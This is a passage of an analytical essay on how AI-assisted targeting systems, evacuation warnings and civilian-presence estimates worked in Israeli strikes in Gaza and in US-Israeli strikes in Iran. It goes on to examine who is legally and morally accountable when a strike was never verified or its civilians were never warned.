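The most obvious remedy is to watch the building. According to Just Security, dozens of drones and border cameras covered Gaza around the clock, and the army could observe any building within minutes. Israeli forces had commonly watched individual buildings in earlier campaigns.

But a drone is much better at showing that people are present than that they are absent. Suppose a house has a 40 percent chance of being occupied, and an hour of watching would reveal someone in 70 percent of occupied houses. If the crew sees nobody, the chance that the house is occupied falls from 40 percent to about 17 percent, or one in six. In 2009 the army watched people leave the Ri'an family's compound and wrongly concluded that it was empty. The soldier who criticised the traffic-light display thought that phoning the residents would have been more accurate than the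 formula, though much slower.

Counting people after a strike can show how wrong the model is. Eleven officers told the Times that the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. +972 Magazine reports one comparison, at a school where three times as many civilians died as the army had estimated were there. One case can't establish a general error rate, but it does show that someone was able to make the comparison.

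The counts must include survivors, because the model estimates occupants. For the Malaka house, including survivors raises the count from 42 to 52. The counts also take time to compile. Most of the family's dead never reached a hospital, so they do not appear in official records, and the first reports of the strike came out three days later, when the phone network returned.

Outside researchers have nonetheless done similar work without the army's access. For *The Killings They Tweeted*, Airwars compared hundreds of air strike clips released by the Israeli military with its own archive of civilian deaths with known locations. It matched the footage to 17 incidents in which more than 400 civilians had died. The army could check a random sample of strikes far more easily, because it has the full footage, the time of each strike and its own estimate.

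A correction factor calculated from a sample would not show which houses are crowded. Suppose the model estimates three people in each of 100 houses. Ninety do hold three, but ten hold 33 because displaced relatives have moved in. The true total is 600, twice the estimate. Doubling every figure would correct the total but leave the figure for every house wrong, with only six people counted in each crowded one. Officers would also need to learn from the sample how to recognise a crowded house, for example by its location or by how many relatives the owner has elsewhere. Just Security proposes recording the type of building and the weapon for the same reason. It acknowledges that no treaty expressly requires reviews after a strike, though 88 states have endorsed a political declaration that supports recording civilian casualties.

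The army could check its totals for large areas against independent displacement data. *Leveraging High-Frequency Digital Data to Analyze Forced Displacement Dynamics* (Darin, Kashyap and Leasure, 2026) used Facebook's advertising tools to estimate daily population changes in Gaza, and found that up to 70 percent of the population was displaced at some point between October 2023 and May 2024. If the army's sector estimates for one governorate added up to 100,000 people but the Facebook data suggested 180,000, it would know that its phone counts were missing people.

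The Facebook data could not show which houses those people were in. The data cover five governorates, count accounts rather than people, and exclude children under 13. They also come from phones, so a long blackout would affect both sources. Short outages would distort them less, because the researchers counted everyone who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days. The series ended on 15 May 2024, when Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped providing audience counts based on users' current location.

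### Do other armed forces do better?

The American officers' warnings suggest they trusted their own methods more, but no armed force is known to have published a systematic comparison of its estimates of civilian presence with later counts. The United States set much lower limits on expected civilian deaths in its war against the Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission, according to +972 Magazine. But a limit of zero protects civilians only if the force knows they are there, and CNA found that forces in Afghanistan sometimes overlooked people inside a building.

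Israel's own strikes provide better evidence. New Lines Magazine's *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* examines a strike on a man named Kourani in a shared residential building. An analyst interviewed for the article thought that Israeli forces had probably used phone location and human sources to identify his apartment, and possibly his room. So the army can sometimes locate one person inside a building very precisely, but that did not mean it had made sure his family was safe. His wife and child survived, which the analyst attributed to "pure luck".

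## Do warnings reach civilians when targets are found faster?

An air force that knows people are in a building still has to reach them. Before 2023, a specialised Israeli team gave some warnings by telephone. Schmitt studied the team on a research trip with Colonel John Merriam, at the army's invitation, and describes it in his Lieber Institute article. The callers spoke fluent Arabic and were trained in the local culture. In an apartment building, they tried to reach the male head of a family, asking for him if a woman or child answered, because they expected him to warn his relatives. When the army planned to hit several buildings, the callers might also phone a local official or an informal community leader. Some calls gave the time of the strike, and the army then watched the area to see whether people had left.

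In August 2014 the army attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Kingsley, officers phoned two neighbours in turn to say a strike was coming nearby, without naming the target, and then used a roof knock. The warnings let everyone escape, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the army attacked him again, at his siblings' home and without warning. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old boy.

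### Warnings in Gaza after October 2023

On the first day of the war, the Israeli high command made roof knocks optional. They had been standard before strikes on suspected ammunition stores and tunnel entrances, but officers told Kingsley that they now rarely used them. International law does not require roof knocks, as the Jerusalem Post points out, but it does require warnings, so an army that drops one method needs another, or a reason why it cannot warn the people in that building. The Israeli military said that the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels, and fighters hiding among civilians affected its ability to take feasible precautions.

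By early December 2023, Israel had sent about 15 million texts and 12 million recorded phone messages, according to Israeli military figures in MPR News' *Israel's map and evacuation messages for Gaza are adding to the chaos*. It had also made more than 40,000 personal calls, or about one for every 300 recorded messages. These figures cover instructions on when and where to evacuate, so they do not show how often anyone warned the residents of a particular building before a strike.

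Recorded messages did not always help. Several people told MPR News that they had received calls listing evacuation zones that did not include their own neighbourhood. They could not tell whether to leave, and many left anyway. Heba Usrof of Khan Younis lived in zone 55, and the evacuation list ended at zone 54. Strikes landed beside her house on two consecutive days. Then, she said, an Israeli soldier contacted a neighbour and told him to leave and to tell everyone else. The soldier did what the old phone team had tried to do, but his warning seems to have come after the first strikes.

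### Two audits of the evacuation messages

From 1 December 2023 the army referred residents to an online map that divided Gaza into numbered blocks. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images and maps, counts 623 blocks. Gaza had 2.3 million residents before the war, so an average block held about 3,700 people, fewer than the 5,900 in an average Israeli alert zone. That was small enough for precise warnings. But Forensic Architecture's *Humanitarian Violence* (2024) cites a Haaretz report that Israeli authorities had drawn the grid half a century earlier, and that commanders had already used an interactive version for eight weeks to plan air strikes and ground manoeuvres. Only some of the blocks followed neighbourhood boundaries that residents knew.

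The BBC searched the army's Arabic-language social media channels for warnings issued since the map appeared, along with leaflets that people had photographed and shared. It grouped hundreds of posts into 26 separate warnings. All of them contained specific information that people could use to escape danger, but 17 also contained errors, and many had more than one.

| Error | Warnings affected | How it could mislead a resident |
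|---|---|---|
| The text lists areas that the map does not shade | 12 | Someone who checks only the map stays |
| The shaded zone cuts a block in two | 10 | A family knows its block but not which half is in danger |
| The map shades areas that the text does not list | 9 | Someone who reads only the text stays |
| Arrows to "safety" point to areas also under evacuation | 7 | People leave one danger for another |

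Three further warnings had errors of their own. One of them listed blocks on the opposite side of Gaza from those on its map.

The army told the BBC that its texts were clear enough and that the arrows obviously showed only a general direction. This answers the complaint about a numbered block that appears in the text but not on the map. It doesn't help people in areas marked only on the map. It also doesn't address the nine warnings that named neighbourhoods, which often spread across many blocks, instead of giving block numbers. The BBC could find no way to work out which blocks these neighbourhoods covered.

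Evacuation orders can be hard for civilians to get and understand. Salah, a father sheltering in Nuseirat, had no electricity or phone signal, and he found an order only after meeting someone whose SIM card could use Egyptian and Israeli networks. The order listed numbered blocks, but the family didn't know which block they were in. His wife looked it up from Britain, and then they saw that the order's map cut their block in two. He left with the children, while some of his relatives stayed until the fighting got worse.

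Forensic Architecture examined orders issued up to mid-February 2024 and found nine in which the shaded areas did not match the blocks, close to the BBC's count of ten. It also found problems that a reader could not have spotted in any single message. On 2 December the army told the people of al-Fukhari to leave, and a day later it told people in Khan Younis to go there. Orders for the Nuseirat camp gave no end date. Families who had left in the winter returned in February, believing it was safe, and air strikes killed some of them.

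Forensic Architecture concludes that the evacuation orders served mass displacement and a genocidal campaign. The map errors alone cannot establish that, because carelessness would produce them too. Israel told the International Court of Justice that the map let it evacuate specific areas temporarily instead of whole regions. Its lawyers showed the court one warning as evidence, but the BBC found that the warning's text listed two blocks missing from its map.

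Janina Dill told the BBC that warnings do not fulfil their function under the law if most of them contain errors or are too unclear for civilians to understand. By the BBC's count, 17 of 26 warnings contained errors, which meets her first condition. The count does not show how many people misunderstood a warning. The army says it cross-checked data on civilian movements after the warnings and that many people received and followed them. The BBC's count and the army's account can both be true, because a flawed warning can still lead most of a neighbourhood to leave.

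### Software that waits for a man to come home

Evacuation orders and roof knocks suit attacks on places, but much of the new software is used to find people. Sources told +972 Magazine that officers loaded names into "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs, which tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his home. The targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Another said the army bombed suspected fighters in their homes "as a first option" because bombing them there was much easier.

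Kingsley's account suggests why it was easier. Cell towers give only the rough location of a phone. When the phone appeared to be near an address linked to its owner, the system flagged his calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to decide whether he was the wanted man. The home address narrowed the rough location to a particular building. If the man was in a market, the same signal would not have shown which stall he was at.

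The Israeli military denied much of what the sources said. One source said the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two.

If the accounts are accurate, the software did more than speed up an existing procedure. Surprise usually matters more against a man than against a building, and the alert comes when his family is likely to be with him. The alert that prompts an officer to attack is therefore also the reason not to phone a warning. A force that worked through a list of names this way could kill families in house after house and claim the surprise exception every time.

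### Can an attacker rely on surprise that it has planned?

A lawyer for the attacker would first argue that, as the warning clause is worded, the exception depends on whether circumstances permit a warning, no matter who created them. A fighter in an armed group does not become immune from attack when he goes home, and every attacker chooses when and where to strike. The US manual allows attackers not to warn where a warning would be "incompatible with legitimate military requirements", and the lawyer would say that killing a particular enemy commander is plainly such a requirement. The lawyer could also point to al-Najjar, who escaped because of the warnings in 2014 and whose group joined the attack of 7 October 2023.

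The opposing argument is that the exception for circumstances that do not permit a warning should not cover circumstances the attacker chose for its own convenience. Otherwise, a force could avoid ever warning the families of listed men by always waiting until the men were at home. Human Rights Watch reasons the same way about time, arguing that a party that deliberately shortens verification cannot use haste as an excuse. On this view, an officer who could have struck a listed man alone on a road cannot cite the need for surprise to justify striking him at home without warning his family.

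Article 57 treats the choice of time and place separately from the warning, and the dispute seems better settled under that choice. Once the man is at home and the attack is under way, surprise may be necessary because a phone call may defeat the attack. But the planners still had to take all feasible precautions in choosing how and when to attack. If another occasion would have achieved much the same result with less danger to civilians, they broke that duty when they chose the home, even if nobody owed the family a warning that evening. If there was no such occasion, they can rely on the need for surprise to justify giving no warning, and the family's expected deaths then count in the proportionality judgement.

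Comparing strikes on fighters at home with strikes outdoors requires estimating how many fighters and civilians each option would kill. An officer told +972 Magazine that a typical calculation was one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose that 100 strikes on homes would kill 90 fighters and 1,000 civilians, while 100 strikes outdoors would kill 60 fighters and 100 civilians. The strikes on homes would kill 30 more fighters and 900 more civilians, or 30 civilians for each additional fighter. A commander who considers only one home strike at a time would count ten civilian deaths and miss this higher ratio.

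Whether a force can feasibly strike a target outdoors depends on its equipment. A program that detects when a phone reaches an address could presumably also detect when it leaves, but following the target down the street might take a drone that the force needs elsewhere. Before October 2023, according to Kingsley, the Israeli army could attack rank-and-file fighters only when they were alone outside. Such attacks were therefore practicable for some targets, but they may not have been practicable within a few weeks against the tens of thousands of people the army had chosen to pursue.

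A force that must hide a planned strike from its target may still be able to warn his neighbours. Schmitt holds that an attacker who can't use one kind of warning must consider others, including general ones. But a warning specific enough to get the neighbours to leave will probably reach the target too, as the calls to al-Najjar's neighbours did.

### Lebanon and Iran

Israel has also attacked without warning outside Gaza, as in strikes in Lebanon in autumn 2024 that killed 49 civilians by Amnesty's count. During Israel's campaigns against Iran, warnings were harder to receive because Israel issued many of them online and the Iranian authorities shut down the internet.

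During the war of June 2025, the Israeli military's Persian-language spokesperson told civilians to leave Tehran's District Three, an area of about 30 square kilometres with more than 350,000 residents, according to Amnesty International UK. That is nearly a hundred times the population of an average block on the Gaza map. Some warnings came in the middle of the night, and some did not make clear whether they meant the city of Tehran (around 10 million people) or the province (around 19 million). Iranian activists later republished the map of District Three with clear boundaries and place names, according to Amnesty International's *Urgent need to protect civilians amid unprecedented escalation in hostilities* (2025). An earlier message had told people across Iran to leave areas with weapons factories, but the public does not know where those are.

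On 16 June, President Trump also posted that everyone should evacuate Tehran immediately. The National (2025) reported that rights groups and Iranian activists denounced the Israeli warnings as ineffective and terrifying. Even a clear order would not have helped everyone, since many residents had nowhere else to stay.

Many Iranians could not see the warnings. *Iran's Internet blackout leaves public in dark* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Arab News, found that they had spent nearly half of the war's first week in a near-total communications blackout. A few stayed connected through virtual private networks and passed news on to others. Some attacks may have come without any warning. Israel struck Evin prison in Tehran for about an hour on the morning of 23 June, and Human Rights Watch knew of no advance warning. Prisoners could not have left, but a warning might have let staff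 and visitors do so.

The 2026 shutdown was longer, lasting 88 days according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). Human Rights Watch reported that internet traffic fell by 98 percent on 28 February, the first day of the war, and that state-affiliated media indicated people could reach only approved websites. An interviewee named Avedian told DW that Israeli evacuation calls did not reach many people in time.

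Some warnings did get through. In April 2026 Israel told Iranians on X not to use trains or stay near railway lines. People had already shared the warning on Iranian platforms that resemble Telegram, the German news agency dpa pointed out, although many users replied that nobody in Iran could read it, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Israelisches Militär warnt Iraner vor Nutzung von Zügen* (2026). cash.ch's *Angriffe auf Schienennetz?* reports that it appeared on one of these platforms six minutes after the original post. Middle East Forum's *Disconnecting the Internet Foreshadows Iran Using Its People as Human Shields* says Persian-language satellite channels based abroad have also spread Israeli warnings, but adds that Iran jams satellite signals.

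Six minutes is fast, but that is only the time until one repost, and we don't know how many travellers saw the warning. A railway warning is also unusually easy to pass on because it applies to the whole country and people know where the tracks are. A warning about one street in Tehran is harder to deliver because it has to reach the people on that street within the hour.

Iran's government is responsible for the shutdown, and Schmitt thinks a defender must warn its own civilians where it can, but the attacker still has a duty to warn them. An attacker who knows that traffic has fallen by 98 percent can't reasonably expect a post on X alone to reach the people at risk, so that warning would fail Schmitt's test for effectiveness. It might pass if the attacker also used broadcasts and knew from experience that local platforms would copy the post. In September 2026, Amnesty International listed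 the lack of effective advance warnings among the apparent failures in three strikes by the US-Israeli coalition.

### How many callers would it take?

Armies can also argue that a fast campaign leaves no time for phone calls. A senior Israeli officer said that the army had to carry out thousands of strikes in a short time to meet an existential threat, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes a day, each strike endangers 20 households, and a warning call to each household takes five minutes. The calls would take 1,000 × 20 × 5 = 100,000 minutes a day. With 1,440 minutes in a day, the force would need about 69 callers working at any time, or roughly 210 people in three shifts.

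The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Change | Callers at work at any time |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| Callers reach three households per strike, which alert the rest | 10 |
| The need for surprise rules out a warning in 600 strikes | 28 |
| The force makes 320 strikes a day | 22 |
| Staff first spend an hour per strike tracing residents' phones | 111 |
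| All the calls fall within the same four hours | 417 |

The figure of 320 is close to the real pace in Gaza. Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets between 7 October and mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and that period included a week's truce. Keeping 22 callers at work in three shifts would take about 67 people. The unit that produced targets reportedly had about 300 soldiers.

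Israel's figures suggest it used far fewer callers than that. At five minutes each, 40,000 personal calls in two months would have kept two or three people busy around the clock. Even if every call concerned a strike, there were only about two per target. The actual number of callers is not public, and unanswered calls would also have taken time.

Fluent Arabic speakers may have been scarcer than soldiers in general. The army needed them to listen to intercepted calls, so anyone phoning families was not available to identify fighters. A commander could reasonably give that military disadvantage a lot of weight in the first days, when Israel feared a second invasion from Lebanon. The shortage is a weaker excuse two months later, after there had been time to recruit and train more callers.

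Simultaneous strikes are a bigger problem for warnings than the daily total. One of +972 Magazine's sources described the air force bombing all the marked houses at five in the morning. If 200 of those houses each had 20 households to call in the last ten minutes, and each call took five minutes, the force would need 2,000 callers. With an hour's notice, it would need about 333. Spreading out the strikes would further reduce the number of callers needed, but it would also give later targets time to hear about the earlier strikes.

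Finding targets faster doesn't by itself leave less time to warn civilians. If software finds a rocket workshop a week before analysts would have, the workshop's heavy machinery will still be there three hours later. There is less time when the target can move, or when the force strikes every target as soon as it is approved. In the second case, the force could delay strikes on fixed targets until someone is free to phone the residents. Twenty callers could warn residents before 288 strikes a day, at 20 households per strike.

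### Labour, surprise or missing phone numbers

More callers would have made little difference before strikes on men in their homes, because the army wanted surprise and so had a reason not to phone. Surprise is a weaker explanation for the lack of warnings before strikes on ammunition stores and tunnel entrances, where warnings had been normal. A shortage of callers could explain it there, but only if recorded calls could not replace live ones. Israel was sending nearly 200,000 recorded messages a day on average, about ten times as many as the 20,000 households in the invented case would need.

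A lack of phone numbers doesn't explain it well either. Kingsley reports that Israel controls Gaza's phone networks, and sources told +972 Magazine that the army's surveillance systems could automatically link individuals to family houses. Searching those links by house should produce a list of people to phone. Yet tracing residents' phones was slow in some cases, perhaps because the links were out of date. Such a list would also miss displaced relatives staying in the house. A live caller can ask who else is there, and a message to every phone near an antenna needs no list, but neither method reaches a phone with a flat battery.

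Watching civilians leave may limit the number of strikes that can be preceded by a warning more than phoning them does. If a drone crew watches each building for half an hour after the call, 1,000 strikes a day would occupy 21 crews at any time. A force that skips this step will not know whether people left after the call.

Automated warnings were used in Gaza, but there is little public evidence of how well anyone checked them. The BBC could not compile data on phone calls because of damage to the network, so its error count covers only posts and leaflets. The army has described checking people's movements after warnings but gave the BBC no figures. Movement across a district also does not show whether a recorded call named the right zone.

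Some of the checks would be simple. A program could compare the block numbers in a warning's text with the blocks shaded on its map and hold back the warning if they differ. This check would have caught several of the errors the BBC found. A recorded call could ask the listener to press a key, so that the sender knows which households have heard it. If no one in a building presses a key, a person could phone a neighbour.

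## Who is answerable when a target was not checked or civilians were not warned?

After a strike on a school, or on an occupied house that a screen showed as empty, an investigator has to find out whose job it was to check the target or warn the people inside. Article 57 only partly answers this, because it does not specify who must give warnings and does not mention the people who maintain databases or set thresholds.

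Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools for parts of their legal judgements, but limits that reliance because people must keep control of targeting decisions. The table's second column therefore lists work that software may do as long as someone can check it. "Silent" marks points where the treaty names no person, though the duty still binds the state or armed group as a whole.

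| Task | What software may do | Who usually acts | On whom the duty falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining target classes | Find people or objects that fit a definition | Senior officers and lawyers | Those who plan or decide; silent on officers who only write definitions |
| Updating data | Compare images, flag old records | Analysts and database staff | Silent; the state owes constant care |
| Setting thresholds | Show the error rate at each setting | Engineers and intelligence officers | Arguably an officer who sets one for a campaign; silent on engineers |
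| Proposing a target | Put forward a name or building | Analysts | Silent |
| Reviewing it | Show the evidence, flag contradictions | The reviewer | Those who plan or decide; the reviewer too, if approval settles the matter in practice |
| Estimating civilian presence | Calculate a figure, with its area and age | Intelligence or planning staff | Those who plan or decide |
| Deciding whether to warn | Show who is at risk and how to reach them | Planners or the commander | Silent |
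| Sending the warning | Select phones, send messages | A calling team or spokesperson | Silent |
| Checking who has left | Count people on video, track phones | Drone crews and analysts | Those who plan or decide, before the strike; silent on a separate duty to watch |
| Cancelling the strike | Raise an alert | The commander or the crew | Silent; on a wide reading, anyone who learns of the problem |

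Most of the gaps concern either warnings or the work done before anyone plans a particular attack. A force can fill them with its own orders. For every strike, it could name one officer who must record that someone warned the residents or explain why nobody did, so that an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

### Why accountability cannot pass to a machine

Governments have repeatedly agreed that people remain accountable when they use AI in war. Blanchard and Bruun cite principles that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons recorded in 2019, a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 and the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI. Blanchard and Bruun apply the same rule to decision-support systems. The United States drafted a political declaration in 2023 that calls for "a responsible human chain of command and control", and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024 (West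 2024, *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*).

The reasons are partly practical, since a program has no money to compensate a family and nobody can imprison it. If responsibility could pass to software, a state could also avoid a legal duty by buying a product. Air Canada tried to shift responsibility this way in a civilian case, arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

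Software can still help cause a death. Devitt (2022), who studies moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, draws on a declaration that distinguishes between the cause of an event, legal liability for it, and the duty to act. If an inquiry found that Maven's recommendation helped cause the strike on the Minab school, it would still have to establish which people should have stopped the strike.

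### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible under international law if an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. West takes this test from articles that the UN's International Law Commission published in 2001. Everything a state's armed forces do in war is attributable to the state, even if soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. A responsible state must end the breach, give suitable guarantees that it will not happen again and make full reparation.

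This test does not require proof of a guilty mind. President Trump said of the Minab strike in June that "Nobody did that on purpose", according to Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* (2026). His statement answers the charge that US forces deliberately killed children, but not the claim that they failed to check the building.

States can dispute either part of the test, attribution or breach. Attribution is disputed for a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran also held US forces responsible for that strike, but The Straits Times reports that US Central Command denied launching any strikes into the city that day. In the Minab case, breach is the harder issue, because the duty to verify is a duty to do everything feasible. The state is answerable at every stage of targeting, but if its forces did everything feasible to verify a target, it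 has not broken that duty, even if they hit a school.

West quotes the scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes, who attributes even the design and programming of an autonomous weapon to the state that deploys it. That seems too broad for software from a private company, since a contractor is not automatically part of the state. But the state is usually still answerable, because the state itself decides whether to buy the software, how to test it and whether to rely on it.

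### Careless, reckless or deliberate

Criminal liability depends on what a particular person knew. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) covers intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. It contains no crime of failing to verify a target or warn civilians. Additional Protocol I makes some attacks on civilians grave breaches if the attacker acts "wilfully". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, that word covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence.

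Under Devitt's working definitions, a negligent person does not consider the probable harm, while a reckless person can foresee it and does nothing to prevent it. The next table applies the distinction to a commander who has a record describing a building as a rocket workshop.

| What the commander did | Breach of IHL? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Made every feasible check, but the building was a home | No | No |
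| Never asked how old the record was, although there was time | Yes | No |
| Realised that the building might since have become a home, and struck without looking | Yes | Possibly, if recklessness is enough |
| Confirmed the workshop, but skipped a phone call that circumstances permitted to the family upstairs | Yes | Not for the silence alone |
| Knew that it was only a home, and struck | Yes | Yes |

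As the fourth row shows, criminal law does little to protect the right to a warning. Even a commander who deliberately gives no warning commits no crime under the ICC's statute if the target is military and the expected harm is not excessive. The missing warning is useful to a prosecutor mainly as evidence of how much harm the commander expected.

The UN mission's findings in September 2026 put the Minab strike in the third row of the table. The mission found that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission's report says the United States "acted wilfully", in the sense of recklessly. The mission classed the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

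Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission attributes awareness to "the US", but a criminal court would have to find a person who was aware. The label "indiscriminate" is also awkward, because it usually describes an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective. The missiles at Minab hit the building that planners had chosen, which suggests a mistaken attack on a civilian object.

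CNN reported that commanders approved targets despite warnings about old records, which could make those commanders answerable. But receiving a general warning may not count as being aware of a substantial risk. Suppose a commander approves 100 targets whose records carry such a warning, and 2 percent of records like these describe buildings that have become civilian. The risk for any one target is 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is civilian is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. The outcome of a trial might depend on whether the judges considered the risk for one target or for the whole batch.

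Failures to warn have led to milder findings. In June 2025, the UN mission said that Israel's reported lack of effective advance warning in Iran, along with the damage and deaths, raised "serious concerns" under IHL, according to The Telegraph India's *Israeli strikes on Iran spark UN concerns over international law violations*. The mission did not allege a crime over the warnings. It made this statement during the war, not in a full report, so the statement shows only the mission's initial view.

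### The commander's criminal responsibility

Commanders can be guilty both for their own acts and orders and for crimes by their subordinates. For subordinates' crimes, West quotes the customary test of whether the commander "knew, or had reason to know" of them. A commander who did must take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to punish them afterwards.

The "had reason to know" standard can reach a careless commander only if a subordinate has committed a crime. An analyst who merely forgot to correct a record has committed no war crime, so the commander has no crime to answer for. A program cannot commit a crime either, so a software error does not meet the requirement. A general could therefore bear command responsibility for Minab only if a subordinate had been at least reckless. Responsibility for the general's own decisions is a separate question.

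For autonomous weapons, West would ask whether the commander reasonably understood how the system works, used it as intended and within the law, and met a commander's legal obligations if it went wrong. The first question also applies to an apartment block with an estimate of zero residents, where it includes whether the commander knew that the figure described a district rather than the building.

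West also separates malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. Neither is a crime if no human was at fault. This defence has limited use in targeting. A stale record, for example, is neither, because people left it uncorrected. Blycha and colleagues add an argument from civil law, where the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. On that reasoning, someone who uses a system known to behave unpredictably cannot excuse a particular mistake as unforeseeable. Criminal intent requires more, but the argument helps show that a force should have planned for mistakes.

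### The reviewer, and blame for other people's faults

A reviewer who approves a target knowing that it is civilian can be guilty of a war crime, whatever the software recommended. The realistic consequence for a careless reviewer is military discipline, which does not require proof of a war crime.

The wrong person can be disciplined. Devitt warns that operators may become "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The public wants someone to answer for a disaster, so the operator is blamed while the people who built, fielded and maintained the system are not. She argues that a person deserves moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide. Ignorance excuses people unless they kept themselves uninformed.

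A lieutenant who has twenty seconds for each name and a screen that hides the age of the data does not understand the situation and has little real chance to intervene. One Israeli officer reportedly described his role as no more than a rubber stamp for the software's output, according to Human Rights Watch. If a strike he approved went wrong, his approval would probably be the easiest fact to prove, although it is the least useful one for an investigator trying to explain the failure.

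Devitt also draws on the scholar Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces usually blame civilian deaths on individual failings and overlook the rules, procedures and training that made the deaths likely. Criminal law can reinforce this habit because it focuses on individual intent.

West considers fears of an "accountability gap" overblown. West argues that many people contribute to every weapon, and that critics wrongly presume someone could be criminally liable whenever civilians die. In West's view, critics should ask whether AI makes it harder than before to hold people and states responsible. Even if no individual is guilty, the state can still be responsible.

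That reply is right about the law, but it does not fully answer Devitt's concern. A state can accept responsibility, pay compensation and still dismiss the lieutenant without changing the threshold. But her concern is partly a prediction. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have taken the blame for faults earlier in the process.

### When many people contribute to one mistake

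Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem" because decisions by many people, from a system's design to its use, shape its behaviour. They expect decision-support systems to make it hard to trace how a particular recommendation came about, especially when the software's output enters the targeting process early.

Minab shows why this makes prosecution difficult. The analyst who noticed the change to the building in 2019 did not know that anyone would attack it, and the planners in 2026 apparently did not know about the change. Officials said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Possibly nobody knew about both the change and the planned attack, which would make it hard to prove that anyone was reckless.

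A claim against the state can consider the conduct of the analyst, the planners and the database staff together, because they all acted for the same government. The United States would have a poor defence here if it replied that each of them behaved reasonably on the information they had. The test is what the force could feasibly have done, and in seven years it could have connected an analyst's tool to a database. West's confidence in state responsibility is best justified in cases like this one.

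Holding someone answerable still depends on evidence. Human Rights Watch lists several reasons why nobody may be able to explain a model's output. The model may offer no readable reasoning, its data may be unknown, the government may classify the details, the company may treat them as trade secrets, or nobody may have kept the documents. Only the first two concern how the software works. States and companies could remove much of the remaining difficulty by agreeing in advance what an investigator may see.

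### What developers owe

Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data behind the Minab strike or for spotting problems in it. That may accurately describe who supplied what, but a supplier that knows its customers expect its software to flag stale information has a strong moral reason to correct that expectation, whatever the contract says. It is not publicly known whether Palantir knew what Central Command staff expected.

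The company later built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. These tools make it more feasible for the armed forces to find outdated records, so they will find it harder to excuse missing another one. The later release doesn't prove that the company should have built the tools earlier, and US courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence.

According to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026), Anthropic opposed letting the Pentagon lift restrictions on the company's software because it feared domestic spying or reckless war planning without humans in the loop. The White House cut ties with Anthropic and classified it as a supply chain risk, and the company sued. The dispute shows that a usage policy is a weak constraint on a state that can change suppliers. Requiring a human to decide would also have made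 no difference at Minab, where people approved the target.

Contracts could require more specific things:

- The supplier discloses error rates, including the conditions in which it measured them.
- The display shows the age of each record and the area that each presence estimate covers.
- The supplier reports known faults, and says which checks the software does not perform.
- The system keeps records that investigators can read.

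The 2023 political declaration already asks states to ensure that their defence staff can audit the data sources and design of military AI. States could most obviously secure that access through a contract, but the contract would not normally give any rights to the family of someone killed in a strike, because the family is not a party to it.

Human Rights Watch points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and address risks linked to their business. In conflicts, they should investigate those risks more thoroughly. The principles are not binding by themselves, but they would make it hard for a company that supplies targeting systems to claim that what happens after delivery is not its concern.

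US courts have been unreceptive to claims over wartime targeting. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the law imposes no duty of care towards people US forces attack in combat. Lawsuits over peacetime harm may go further. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. A ruling against OpenAI would not settle what duty a developer owes to people in a war zone.

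### Investigations

The armed force that carried out a strike usually investigates it first. After the bombing of the elementary school in Minab, members of Congress tried to make the process public. In March, Senate Democrats wrote to ask whether the military had drawn up a no-strike list before the war and whether it had used AI in targeting, and requested answers within a week. House Democrats asked what part AI had played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations". None of the letters had received a substantive reply by July, according to Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

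More than two dozen senators then demanded an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to keep it from happening again. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing, as ARY News' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports.

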